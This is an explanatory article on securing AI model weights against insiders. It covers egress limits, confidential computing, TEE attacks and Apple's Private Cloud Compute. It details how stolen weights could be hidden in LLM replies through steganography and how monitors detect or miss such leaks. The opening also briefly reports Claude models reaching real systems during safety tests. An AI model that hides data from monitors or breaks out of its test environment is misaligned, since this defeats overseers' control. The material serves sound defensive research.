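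According to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, Anthropic later hardened its test environments and added real-time monitoring after Claude models reached real systems during safety tests. These measures contain a model under test but do little to stop an employee from copying one.

### RAND's five levels

Anthropic's industry recommendations refer to a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, from the 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. This scale is separate from Anthropic's ASL numbers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises each security level by the attackers it can probably stop.

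| Level | Attackers it can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort or no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions |

SL3 explicitly mentions insiders. The higher levels presumably cover more dangerous ones, because an intelligence service can recruit an employee as well as break into a network. Despite the shared number, ASL-3 covers fewer insiders than SL3 as summarized here, because it excludes everyone with access to the systems that process weights.

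Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4 for AI systems that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for fully automated AI research. According to Blockchain News, which was reporting on Anthropic's citation of a RAND study, RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic has written that it may eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside.

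*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from RAND and Irregular, drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. These participants ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the most important priority. Confidential computing, which protects weights inside a TEE while a model runs, came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh, and Irregular sells security assessments. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and RAND asked its peer reviewers to look for bias arising from it.

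In the earlier *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. Respondents rated eight areas as highly important but not tractable, meaning that they did not expect $10 million over two years to bring significant, measurable progress. These included access control, key management for weights, supply-chain integrity and confidential computing, which suggests why some important measures make slow progress. Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and they rated only the areas they knew, so some averages rest on three or four answers. Both rankings are useful for deciding what to fund, but they record opinions about future work.

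### How long a terabyte takes to leave

Egress limits are the least conventional of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls, and the company called its first version preliminary. They apply to the computing environments that hold the weights. If a model's weights take up *S* bytes and data can leave at *r* bits per second, copying them out takes

*t* = 8*S* / *r* seconds,

because a byte is eight bits. For one terabyte, or 10^12 bytes, the result is:

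| Limit | Time for 1 terabyte to leave |
|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

At 100 megabits a second, a thief who starts copying the model on Friday evening finishes before the security team returns on Monday. At 1 megabit a second, the copy takes 93 days, which gives the team more time to notice, but the thief still gets the whole model if nobody does.

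If the security team had, hypothetically, a 2% chance of discovering the transfer on any given day, it would have about a 2% chance of stopping the 22-hour theft and about an 85% chance of stopping the 93-day one. If the daily chance were zero, it would stop neither. Google took 19 months to act on Ding's first upload, long enough for a thief limited to 1 megabit a second to copy a terabyte six times.

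The daily chance of detection may also fall as the transfer slows down. At 1 megabit a second, about 11 gigabytes leave each day, which may be hard to distinguish from normal traffic. Anthropic intends to block suspicious transfers when it sees unusual bandwidth use, so a patient thief would try to keep his usage ordinary. But Rinberg and colleagues note that a model stolen over months or years may no longer be valuable by the time the last part arrives.

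A limit on outbound traffic must also apply to all exits combined. Rinberg and colleagues describe an attacker who compromises 10,000 servers and takes a ten-thousandth of the weights from each. If each server could send 1 megabit a second, together they could send a terabyte in about 13 minutes. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would also help the attacker. At a total of 1 megabit a second, it would cut the time needed to send a terabyte of weights from 93 days to 23.

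Tight bandwidth limits suit text generation better than many other uses of AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes giving a group of, say, 128 chips enough outside bandwidth to answer users but too little to take part in a large training run spread over many sites. The proposal was designed for treaties between states, but it likewise relies on replies being much smaller than other data.

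If a popular service sends out a terabyte of replies a day, it needs about 93 megabits a second on average, so its operator cannot lower the limit on outbound bandwidth to 1 megabit a second without cutting off customers. A thief who controls the servers could hide the weights inside the replies.

### Checking replies for hidden weights

Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to detect steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking material, in a language model's replies. A model produces text one token, or piece of a word, at a time, and usually several tokens would fit. A corrupted server could send "glad" to mean 0 and "happy" to mean 1. The reader would see a normal reply, while an accomplice who knows the code could recover the hidden bits.

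An honest server does not choose freely between "glad" and "happy". In one common method, it gives every candidate token *i* the score

*l*ᵢ / *T* + *g*ᵢ

and sends the token with the highest score. Here *l*ᵢ is the model's own rating of the token, *T* is a setting that controls how varied the text is, and *g*ᵢ is a random number generated from a starting value called the seed. Anyone who has the weights, the prompt, the settings and the seed can repeat the calculation. If it gives "happy" and the server sent "glad", something is wrong.

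The proposed system logs prompts, replies and seeds, and a separate, trusted server recalculates a random sample of the replies. The server can check a whole reply in a single pass through the model, which uses fewer resources than generating it did. This form of verifiable compute is directly relevant to theft because it checks the channel through which the weights would leave.

Small rounding differences between machines complicate the check, because they can change the result when two tokens have almost the same score. In the experiments, the next token was uncertain for this reason at about 2% of positions. An attacker can hide bits there without standing out. If the checker would accept *A*ₜ different tokens at position *t*, the reply can carry at most

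Σ log₂ *A*ₜ

hidden bits. A position with one acceptable token carries nothing, and a position with two carries one bit. If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens, a reply of 500 tokens can carry about 10 bits, little more than a single letter.

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four models whose weights are public, using 500 prompts from a collection of real conversations and replies of up to 500 tokens. In their main result, for the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information that an attacker could extract to less than 0.5%, which slows a theft by a factor of more than 200. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model through a service with about a terabyte of traffic a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one, while customers would keep the full connection speed.

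The abstract gives the false-positive rate as below 10^−2, or 1%, but the introduction gives it as 10^−2 %, which is a hundred times lower. If the rate applies to single tokens, an honest reply of 500 tokens would contain about five false alarms at the higher figure. At the lower figure, about one such reply in 20 would contain a false alarm. An operator would need to know which figure is right before deciding how many investigators to hire.

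The result also depends on several assumptions:

- The checking server is honest, and nobody has tampered with its code.
- Nobody can alter the log without leaving a trace.
- The attacker cannot predict or influence which replies the server will check.
- Every outgoing message answers a recorded prompt.
- The weights have no other way out, such as a stolen disk, a developer's laptop or signals hidden in the timing of replies.

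An insider could break some of these assumptions. An engineer who administers the checking server might disable it, and one who can copy a checkpoint to her laptop doesn't need to hide it in replies. The method protects against whoever controls the servers that handle user requests, whether an employee or an outsider.

The experiment measured how many bits an attacker could hide, so it supports the claim that checking can limit this kind of theft. It does not show that checking has reduced insider incidents at any company. The result is not independent evidence, because one of its authors also works at Anthropic, an obvious potential user of such a system.

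### From a suspicious token to an alarm

Rinberg and colleagues let operators decide how many suspicious tokens should raise an alarm. This choice matters because even a very low error rate per token adds up. At a rate of 0.01%, 250 honest replies of 280 tokens each would produce about seven false alarms.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), a workshop paper again co-written by Anthropic's Keri Warr, turned the 2025 method into a standing alarm that goes off at the first token classed as dangerous. In one simulated attack, the server did not know the random numbers that decide the honest token. The alarm missed this attack on all four models tested and went off for every harmless series of 250 replies. It missed the attack because the attacker sent only tokens that the model rated highly, which the method classes as suspicious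 rather than dangerous. The false alarms occurred because honest rounding differences sometimes produced a low-rated token, which the method classes as dangerous. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues chose this trigger, so its failure does not refute the limit on hidden information that Rinberg and colleagues calculated.

The replacement collects evidence over many replies. It looks for mismatches at positions where the expected token won by a clear margin, because rounding errors seldom change those. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each reply by

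1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*).

*A* is 1 if the reply contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest replies contain one, and *λ*, chosen before the reply arrives, controls how much the score changes. Suppose *q* is 10% and *λ* is 5. A mismatch multiplies the score by 5.5, and a reply without one halves it. If 10% of replies contain a mismatch, the average factor is exactly 1, so honest traffic doesn't raise the score on average. The full monitor averages seven such scores, each for a different margin, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance that honest traffic ever reaches that threshold is at most 0.5%, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in estimating *q* limits the chance of any false alarm to 1%. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, the model and the serving software resemble those used to estimate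 *q*.

This monitor caught the same attack in every simulated series, typically within 6 to 14 replies, and raised no false alarms. A stronger attacker, who knows the seed and hides bits only where harmless mismatches are common, was harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor detected a leak of 0.026 bits per token after about 85 replies. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the 2025 headline result, the monitor detected no leak within 250 replies, even at 0.030 bits per token, the highest rate tested.

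At that rate, a terabyte of weights would need about 260 trillion tokens, which could make the theft too slow to be worthwhile. A 256-bit encryption key would need about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 average-length replies. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues accept that their monitor does not prevent the theft of such small secrets.

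## Confidential computing on GPUs

Confidential computing means running a program inside a TEE and giving it secrets only after it passes attestation. It protects data while the program is using it, which disk and network encryption do not. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that methods for computing directly on encrypted numbers are not yet fast enough for AI models. A server therefore has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, and on an ordinary server an administrator can then read them from memory.

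Most large models run on GPUs. NVIDIA's H100 was the first commercial GPU with a trusted execution environment (TEE), and its successors, the Blackwell generation, also have one. The GPU's TEE depends on a CPU with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. Both create a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the CPU encrypts. No other part of the server receives the key, including the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones.

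NVIDIA has published few details of its confidential computing design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it by intercepting the messages between NVIDIA's software and an H100. The GPU keeps its data in a protected region of its own memory, behind a firewall, and data is encrypted when it travels between the CPU and GPU. The researchers also tried to read the GPU's control settings as an attacker on the host would. With the protection on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 fields returned nonzero values, and the researchers called on NVIDIA to explain what those fields do.

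Sources disagree about whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), they do, while the H100 does not. Yin and Wang (2026) write in *The Serialized Bridge* that Blackwell relies on the firewall alone, but the study they cite, by Gu and colleagues, examined the H100. Either way, an administrator working over the network has to get past the firewall. Encryption matters more against someone who can open the chip's packaging, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

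### One start-up, step by step

Suppose a developer wants to run its model on a cloud company's server. The encrypted weights are in cloud storage, and the decryption key is on the developer's key server. The steps below combine Gu and colleagues' account of the GPU with the key release process that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe.

1. The GPU contains a secret key that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacture. NVIDIA has also signed a certificate that ties this key to this particular GPU.
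2. The small control processors inside the GPU start in a fixed order. Each piece of their firmware needs a valid NVIDIA signature before it can run.
3. The confidential virtual machine starts, and the server measures its software layer by layer. In a common scheme, the measurement after layer *i* is *m*ᵢ = *H*(*m*ᵢ₋₁, *H*(*c*ᵢ)), where *c*ᵢ is the code of that layer and *H* is a cryptographic hash. Since each value includes the one before it, a change to any layer changes the final result.
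4. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret. On an H100 they derive 44 keys from it, for different kinds of traffic between them.
5. The GPU signs a report with 64 records of its firmware and settings, and the processor signs another about the virtual machine. A verifier checks that the GPU's certificates lead back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA hasn't revoked them. It then compares the measurements with approved values, which NVIDIA publishes for the GPU and the developer must supply for its own software. A single mismatch fails the check.
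6. The virtual machine has created a fresh pair of keys and put the public one in its signed report. If the check succeeds, the key server encrypts the weights' key with that public key. Someone who intercepts the reply can't use it, because the matching private key exists only inside the virtual machine.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts them into its protected memory.

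NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* assigns evaluating the evidence to an attestation service and releasing the key to a key broker. In zero-trust terms, these are the policy decision point and the policy enforcement point, respectively. The request comes from a machine instead of an employee, and the machine's measurements replace a password and a second login factor.

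### The design from Anthropic and Pattern Labs

The security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, published its design with Anthropic in June 2025. The design covers inference, the stage at which a finished model answers prompts. It treats the model's owner, the customer who sends the prompts and the company that provides the servers as potential threats to one another.

The design centres on a small program, the loader, which runs inside the TEE. The loader fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key, runs the model and returns the answers. Its source code contains no secrets, so all three parties can inspect it. Everything else on the server counts as hostile, including the software that starts the loader and carries its messages.

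Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes the version the company was building for itself. Most of the software that serves Claude stays outside the trusted part, where engineers can change it often without endangering the weights. The loader accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which is meant to ensure that several engineers have reviewed the code. Google's Binary Authorization for Borg similarly stops a program from starting if it fails a check, but in Anthropic's design a failed attestation also leaves the weights encrypted.

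Anthropic's version still relied on its cloud providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor, so it fell short of the full scheme in a way that matters for insider threats. This was because not every AI chip the company used supported confidential computing, and methods for sharing encrypted memory with such chips were not yet well established. Anthropic called the work early research and did not promise a product.

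The design also does not cover training or backups. While a developer is training a model, its researchers may have unencrypted copies, and even a perfect TEE around the finished model does not protect those copies.

### What changes for five insiders

| Insider | Example of misuse | Effect of confidential computing |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud administrator | Reads weights from a server's memory | Blocked, barring a flaw in the TEE |
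| Data-centre technician | Attaches equipment to the server | Partly blocked |
| Engineer who approves software | Approves a loader that leaks weights | Not blocked, but visible if someone checks the measurements |
| Administrator of the key service | Changes the rule for releasing the key | Visible in logs; blocked only in some designs |
| Authorised user | Asks the model for help with a crime | Untouched |

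Among insiders, confidential computing protects best against the cloud administrator. Anand Kashyap, chief executive of the confidential-computing vendor Fortanix, argues in Federal News Network that the hardware denies data access even to an administrator who holds every credential, and to a thief using the administrator's account. His argument is consistent with how the technology works, though he gives no figures for incidents. An administrator who inspects an ordinary server can often read the data on it, whereas confidential computing lets the administrator manage the server but see only encrypted memory.

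Some information still leaks. Gu and colleagues examined six routes by which data moves between the virtual machine and an H100. They found that the route for control commands encrypted the contents but not most of the accompanying details, so an attacker on the host could follow the status of commands and might be able to repeat, reorder or drop some. The researchers could not assess the route used by CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on its GPUs, because key parts of its code are closed. This leaves a considerable gap in the outside evidence, since AI software depends heavily on that route.

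When a model is too large for one GPU, the customer may be unable to verify how the GPUs running it are connected. Yin and Wang tested a server with eight Blackwell B300 GPUs, where software on the host decides how the GPUs connect. A customer can verify each GPU but not that software or the routes it has set. An administrator who controls that software can therefore influence connections that attestation does not cover.

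The administrator can also shut the service down, which confidential computing does not try to prevent, or copy the encrypted weights and wait for the key to leak. The administrator may not have to wait long if the developer keeps its key in the cloud provider's own key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the provider then effectively has access to the key.

The engineer who approves software keeps nearly all of her power. If she approves a loader that sends the weights to an outside address, attestation will confirm that the server is running that loader, and the key server will release the key. The TEE will then protect the loader from interference.

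The defences against a malicious engineer are the ones that Google uses for ordinary code, with some additions. A second engineer can review the source. To make sure that the compiled loader matches the reviewed source, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Each party can then build the loader and compare the results. This catches an engineer who tampers with the file after review, but not one who slips a subtle flaw past the reviewer.

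If engineers replace a loader to fix a security hole but leave the old version on the list of approved measurements, an insider can start the old version, pass attestation and exploit the hole. A loader running in debug mode, which lets others watch it work, creates a similar opening if the key server accepts it. The list of approved measurements therefore needs as much care as a list of employees with access to the weights.

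Attestation at least makes the engineer's choice harder to hide, because each report contains the measurement of the software that ran. An investigator can compare it with the versions that colleagues reviewed, and a public log, like Apple's for Private Cloud Compute, lets outsiders do the same. But if the key server has already released the key, the weights may be stolen before anyone sees this evidence. Anthropic has considered adding an egress limit at the loader, which would slow such a theft even if an attacker controlled the rest of the server. The limit would have to be placed where the same engineer couldn't remove it.

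The administrator of the key service may not need to touch the TEE to get the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an intruder who takes over a developer's main cloud account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, changes the rule on who may decrypt them to include himself, and decrypts them on an ordinary machine. A dishonest employee with the same rights could do this too.

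The developer can place the key service in any of three locations, and each leaves a different person in charge:

| Location of the key service | Who could still obtain the weights |
|---|---|
| The cloud company's standard service | The developer's cloud administrators, and possibly the cloud company |
| A machine that the developer runs | Whoever administers that machine |
| Inside the TEE | Whoever approves the TEE's software |

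The last option comes closest to blocking this insider, because the key is created inside the TEE and never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's study of weight security as effectively requiring it at levels SL4 and SL5. It's also the hardest to build. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key may be lost when the machine is switched off. The option also shifts power from the administrator to the engineer who approves software, so that engineer becomes the new insider threat unless approval requires two people.

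Cheaper measures also help, such as logging each decryption, preferably where the key administrator can't edit the log, and keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the model. Anthropic was also exploring key servers run by independent parties that check the trusted code themselves. If two such parties had to agree to release the key, neither party's administrator could release it alone.

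An authorised user passes every check because the system is meant to answer their prompts. Such a user can ask for help with fraud or collect many answers to train an imitation of the model. NVIDIA explicitly excludes application flaws from its protection, so a malicious prompt that exploits a bug in the loader is also a risk.

Confidential computing can even make this user harder to supervise. If a customer's device encrypts each prompt so that only the TEE can read it, employees at the AI company can't read prompts, whether to snoop on customers or to investigate abuse. Cohere sells a similar service, which according to its *Security Model* protects prompts and responses even from the operator of the infrastructure. A company that wants both privacy and supervision has to run its filters inside the TEE. Anthropic has suggested that the loader might refuse to run a prompt without a signature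 from a safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests.

### The technician and the physical attacks of 2025

A technician who can open a server's case can tamper with it without an account. Three attacks published in 2025 showed how serious this risk is. All three targeted the connection between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Access needed | Approximate cost | Result |
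|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | The motherboard of a server with DDR4 memory | $50 | Reached data protected by AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's older SGX |
| WireTap | The memory of a DDR4 server | Up to $1,000 | Compromised the TEE's protection |
| TEE.fail | The memory of a DDR5 server, plus control of its operating system's core | Under $1,000 | Extracted secret keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP |

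According to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue developed WireTap. Both attacks worked only on older DDR4 memory, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes. TEE.fail takes about three minutes and works on DDR5, so buying newer machines no longer protects against this kind of attack.

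TEE.fail also has the most serious consequences for AI. The keys it extracted included attestation keys, some from fully updated machines (The Hacker News, 2025). Anyone with such a key can sign a false report about the software on a machine. The researchers used the stolen keys to defeat NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads outside any TEE, without breaking into the GPU. In the start-up sequence described above, the confidential virtual machine on the processor handles the decrypted weights before the GPU does, so the GPU's protection depends on the processor's.

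Intel and AMD did not plan to fix TEE.fail, according to SC Media. Both companies had changed their software after BadRAM, an earlier attack from 2024 that cost $10 according to SecurityWeek, but KU Leuven says its newer attack shows that the underlying hardware is still exposed.

The chip makers can reply that they never promised to stop this kind of attack. Keysight writes that the threat models for confidential computing, which define the attackers a system is meant to resist, have always excluded physical ones. But the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe excludes only sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip, and allows for an attacker who has physical access to the server and can read its main memory. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body quoted by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, aims to make access by a server's operator no longer "an economically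 or logically viable attack". By that standard, the chip makers' defence is weak if the equipment costs less than $1,000 and the target is a leading AI model.

Buyers may not notice the exclusion. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide, repeats a vendor's claim that such hardware is tamper-proof against physical access. SecurityWeek says the technologies that Battering RAM broke are meant to protect data even from malicious insiders. A customer could reasonably assume that those insiders include the person who replaces faulty memory.

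These attacks favour insiders because an outsider first has to get into the data centre and spend time unobserved with the right server. A technician already has a badge and a routine reason to handle memory. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system. At a large cloud company, a technician may not have that control, so she would need an accomplice or a stolen account. At a small firm with its own server room, one person may have both physical access and control of the operating system.

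An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose that 200 cloud administrators, 50 technicians and 15 people who approve software or manage keys could each take the weights alone. With the same 0.1% yearly chance per person as in the code-review example, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^265 ≈ 23%.

If confidential computing stopped all the administrators and technicians, 15 people would remain and the risk would fall to 1.5%. If the technicians could still succeed, the risk would fall only to 6.3%. That is still a large improvement, but most of the remaining risk would come from the technicians, whom the TEE was supposed to exclude.

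Stolen attestation keys are a threat even if the developer's own building is secure. If a key server accepts any genuine processor and GPU, a thief could in principle buy a machine, extract its keys and use them to request the weights from elsewhere. The developer can make this harder by releasing keys only to specific machines that it knows are in guarded rooms, much as a zero-trust system checks an employee's laptop against an inventory. Each NVIDIA GPU has its own certificate, so the developer can keep a list of approved ones. For SL4 and SL5, RAND's study calls for TEEs with protection against physical attacks. After TEE.fail, a developer can't assume that an ordinary server has this protection, so locks, cameras and two-person rules for opening a server are still necessary.

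### What the protection costs in speed

The GPU itself calculates almost as fast in confidential mode. Yin and Wang measured 99.8% of normal speed for a standard calculation on a B300. The delay comes from moving data between the CPU and the GPU, where transfers over a single channel fell to about a fifth of their usual rate. The overhead therefore depends on how often a program moves data, which is why published figures range from about 1% to more than 40%.

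*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, by Wang, Waqas and Smith of Mozilla's Anonym (2026), reports tests of two models on a single H100 in Google's cloud. Confidential mode increased the wait for the first piece of an answer by 21.8% for the smaller model and 27.8% for the larger one. The paper gives throughput losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but it divides the difference by the lower, confidential speed. Measured against normal speed, throughput fell by 15.0% and 17.5%. The paper's figures are still useful for planning because they show the extra capacity needed to make up the loss, about 18 or 21 more GPUs for every 100. The tests ran with Secure Boot, another safeguard, switched off, so they don't measure the slowdown on a fully secured system.

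Confidential computing carries a larger performance penalty when models are swapped in and out of the GPU, because all the weights have to cross the encrypted link each time. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that an H100 handled 45–70% more work without the protection under these conditions. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the penalty on an H200 shrinks as more requests are processed together and as prompts get longer.

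Two confidential-computing companies have published tests on Blackwell chips. Yin and Wang, of Phala, found that much of the speed lost in confidential mode was due to standard software trying to overlap several transfers, which the mode doesn't allow. Changing one setting recovered 57% of the lost speed in their main test. They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), from Confidential.ai, reports losses of 30–40% with standard software and 1–3% after tuning.

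| Test | Hardware | Workload | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Several models, swapped in and out | 31–41% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, before tuning | Qwen3.6-27B | 13% |
| Yin and Wang | B300, before tuning | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25% |
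| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, after tuning | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training two models of 41 and about 43 billion parameters | 10–13% |

Both companies benefit if customers believe the protection barely slows performance, so their lowest figures need independent confirmation. Yin and Wang's explanation of the delay is more convincing than any single number, because they varied one setting at a time and the performance loss changed as they predicted. They acknowledge that most of their main results come from single runs on a machine they had to return.

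A performance loss of 3%, or even 15%, is a modest sacrifice for keeping hundreds of administrators away from a valuable model. Protecting training matters more against insiders at the developer, who can otherwise copy the weights before anyone encrypts them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either training inside a TEE or hardening the training servers and destroying the unencrypted copies afterwards. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10–13%, which suggests that the first option is practical on one server. However, the largest models train on thousands of GPUs across many servers, and the test did not measure the slowdown from protecting traffic between them.

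## Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is the system Apple announced in 2024 to run AI requests on its servers. Apple Intelligence, the AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs, uses it when a task is too large for the device. PCC is designed mainly to prevent Apple's own staff from reading customers' data.

That data can be very private. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that macOS 15.4 used PCC to summarise emails and draft replies. The device doesn't notify the user when it contacts PCC, and no setting restricts Apple Intelligence to on-device models.

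Apple's servers have to decrypt a request to answer it, so Apple has to keep its staff away from the decrypted data. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's assessment, calls the design "exceptional".

### Five requirements, five ways to misuse access

Apple's design post, *Private Cloud Compute*, sets five requirements. Each blocks a way an administrator at Apple might try to read one customer's emails.

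An insider could start with the load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. At many services it decrypts traffic, and Apple warns that such a machine could record thousands of requests during troubleshooting. Apple's requirement of *enforceable guarantees* means privacy can't depend on the load balancer. The customer's device encrypts each request for particular servers, called nodes, and the load balancer has no key to decrypt it.

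Under *stateless computation*, a node must not show a request to staff while processing it or keep it after answering. The node's software deletes the data. As a second safeguard, the Secure Enclave, a security processor, creates a new disk encryption key at every restart and doesn't save the old one, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable. Until the restart, a faulty or malicious program could still use what it had stored there.

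Apple's rule of *no privileged runtime access* forbids an insider from opening a remote shell to type commands on a running node. The nodes have no remote shell, debugging tools or general-purpose logging, and only logs and metrics that Apple has specified in advance can leave them. The rule applies even during an outage, whereas Google lets developers override its code check in an emergency.

An insider who controlled one node would want a particular customer's requests sent to it. *Non-targetability* is meant to prevent this. A relay run by another company hides the device's internet address, and the request carries a credential that shows the device may use PCC without identifying its owner. The load balancer offers each device a subset of nodes without knowing whose device it is, so it can't direct a particular customer's requests to the compromised node.

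Suppose, for illustration, that there are 1,000 nodes and each device encrypts a request for 10 of them, chosen at random. An insider who controlled one node could decrypt 1% of all requests. If the customer she is targeting sends 20 requests, she has a chance of 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, of being able to decrypt at least one. She would still have to recognise the customer from the contents, though an email may well include a name.

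The credentials can also link a device's requests to each other. Each device has a long-lived token, which it exchanges for batches of one-time tokens. Dittmar and colleagues found that each one-time token is stored with a value, called a salt, that ties it to the long-lived token. Someone with both tokens and the salt could tell which requests came from the same device. Apple limits this risk by giving all three only to the node that processes the request, but in this example she controls that node.

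Her remaining option is to run software of her own. *Verifiable transparency* addresses this with a public log.

### How the public log works

1. Apple publishes the measurement of each software release in a log that allows only additions. Nobody can remove an entry without leaving evidence.
2. A node starts the release. Its hardware accepts only code that Apple has signed and approved for that node, and it produces an attestation of what is running.
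3. The customer's device gets a list of nodes from the load balancer. It checks each node's certificate and looks for the attested measurement in the log.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only nodes that passed can decrypt it.
5. Apple publishes the software itself within 90 days of the log entry, or earlier if the relevant software updates come out first. Researchers can compare it with the logged measurement and run it on a Mac.

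In zero-trust terms, the customer's phone is the policy decision point, and it decides whether to trust the company's server.

An engineer at Apple could add code that copies prompts. If she installs it on a node without logging it, phones will not encrypt requests for that node, so the code receives no prompts to copy. If she gets the altered release signed and logged, the node receives requests, but the entry stays in the log, where anyone can find it. A colleague who compares the log with the list of approved releases could spot the extra entry the same day, but an outsider might wait up to 90 days for the software needed to understand it.

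The log therefore prevents unlisted software from receiving readable requests, but it only records what listed software might do. It also works only if everyone sees the same log. Otherwise, someone who controlled it might show phones an extra entry and hide that entry from researchers, so Apple's research tools check the log's consistency.

### A harmful release that passes

Phones will accept software that keeps customers' data, whether through malice or by mistake, if Apple releases it properly. Husain and Nguyen (2026) built a small demonstration of this problem in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*. They were concerned about Apple Reference Image, a feature that sends raw photographs to PCC to certify that they came from a real camera.

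Their demonstration ran on ordinary computers, with simplified versions of attestation and the log. Two server programs resized photographs, and one of them secretly saved extra data. Both programs were in the log, and in tests with 27 photographs, the client accepted both and received identical files from them. When the researchers removed the log entry for the program that saved extra data, the client rejected that program.

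The extra data was a gradient, the numbers that training uses to adjust a model. For one neuron in the first layer, with weights *W* and bias *b*, and a single photograph *x*, the gradients of the error *L* satisfy

∂*L*/∂*W* = (∂*L*/∂*b*) · *x*.

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives *x*, provided the bias gradient isn't zero. The researchers recovered the 64-by-64-pixel version of every photograph almost exactly, so the saved record, which looked like training statistics, was effectively a copy of the picture.

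Husain and Nguyen put the dishonest program in the log themselves, so the client was certain to accept it. Their test did not reproduce PCC's restrictions on what can leave a node. An Apple engineer who tried this would have to get around those restrictions or loosen them in the same release. The test is also not evidence that Apple trains on customers' photographs.

The more useful result is the size of the stolen data, about 48 kilobytes per record. With an egress limit of 1 megabit a second, a terabyte of weights would take 93 days to copy out, but about 220,000 such records could leave every day. A limit that protects weights well may therefore do almost nothing to protect customers' data. Husain and Nguyen recommend turning off permanent storage and outbound connections unless the task needs them, and having any exceptions independently audited.

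### What outsiders have checked

Outside inspection is the main defence against a harmful release. Apple gave auditors and selected researchers early access, then opened its research tools to everyone in October 2024. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can run the node software in a virtual machine, modify it and read the source code of some important components. Apple offers up to $1 million for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with arbitrary permissions, and up to $100,000 for a way to run unattested code from a privileged network position. One bounty category covers attacks that start from access to internal interfaces, which an insider might have.

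A researcher at the security company Sentry used these tools to find a serious flaw in the program that sets up a node as it starts. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), the program didn't check where the files in a downloaded archive would go, so a malicious archive could write files with the highest privileges. In Apple's research environment, the researcher redirected the node's telemetry (the operational data it reports) to an outside server. Sentry says Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery.

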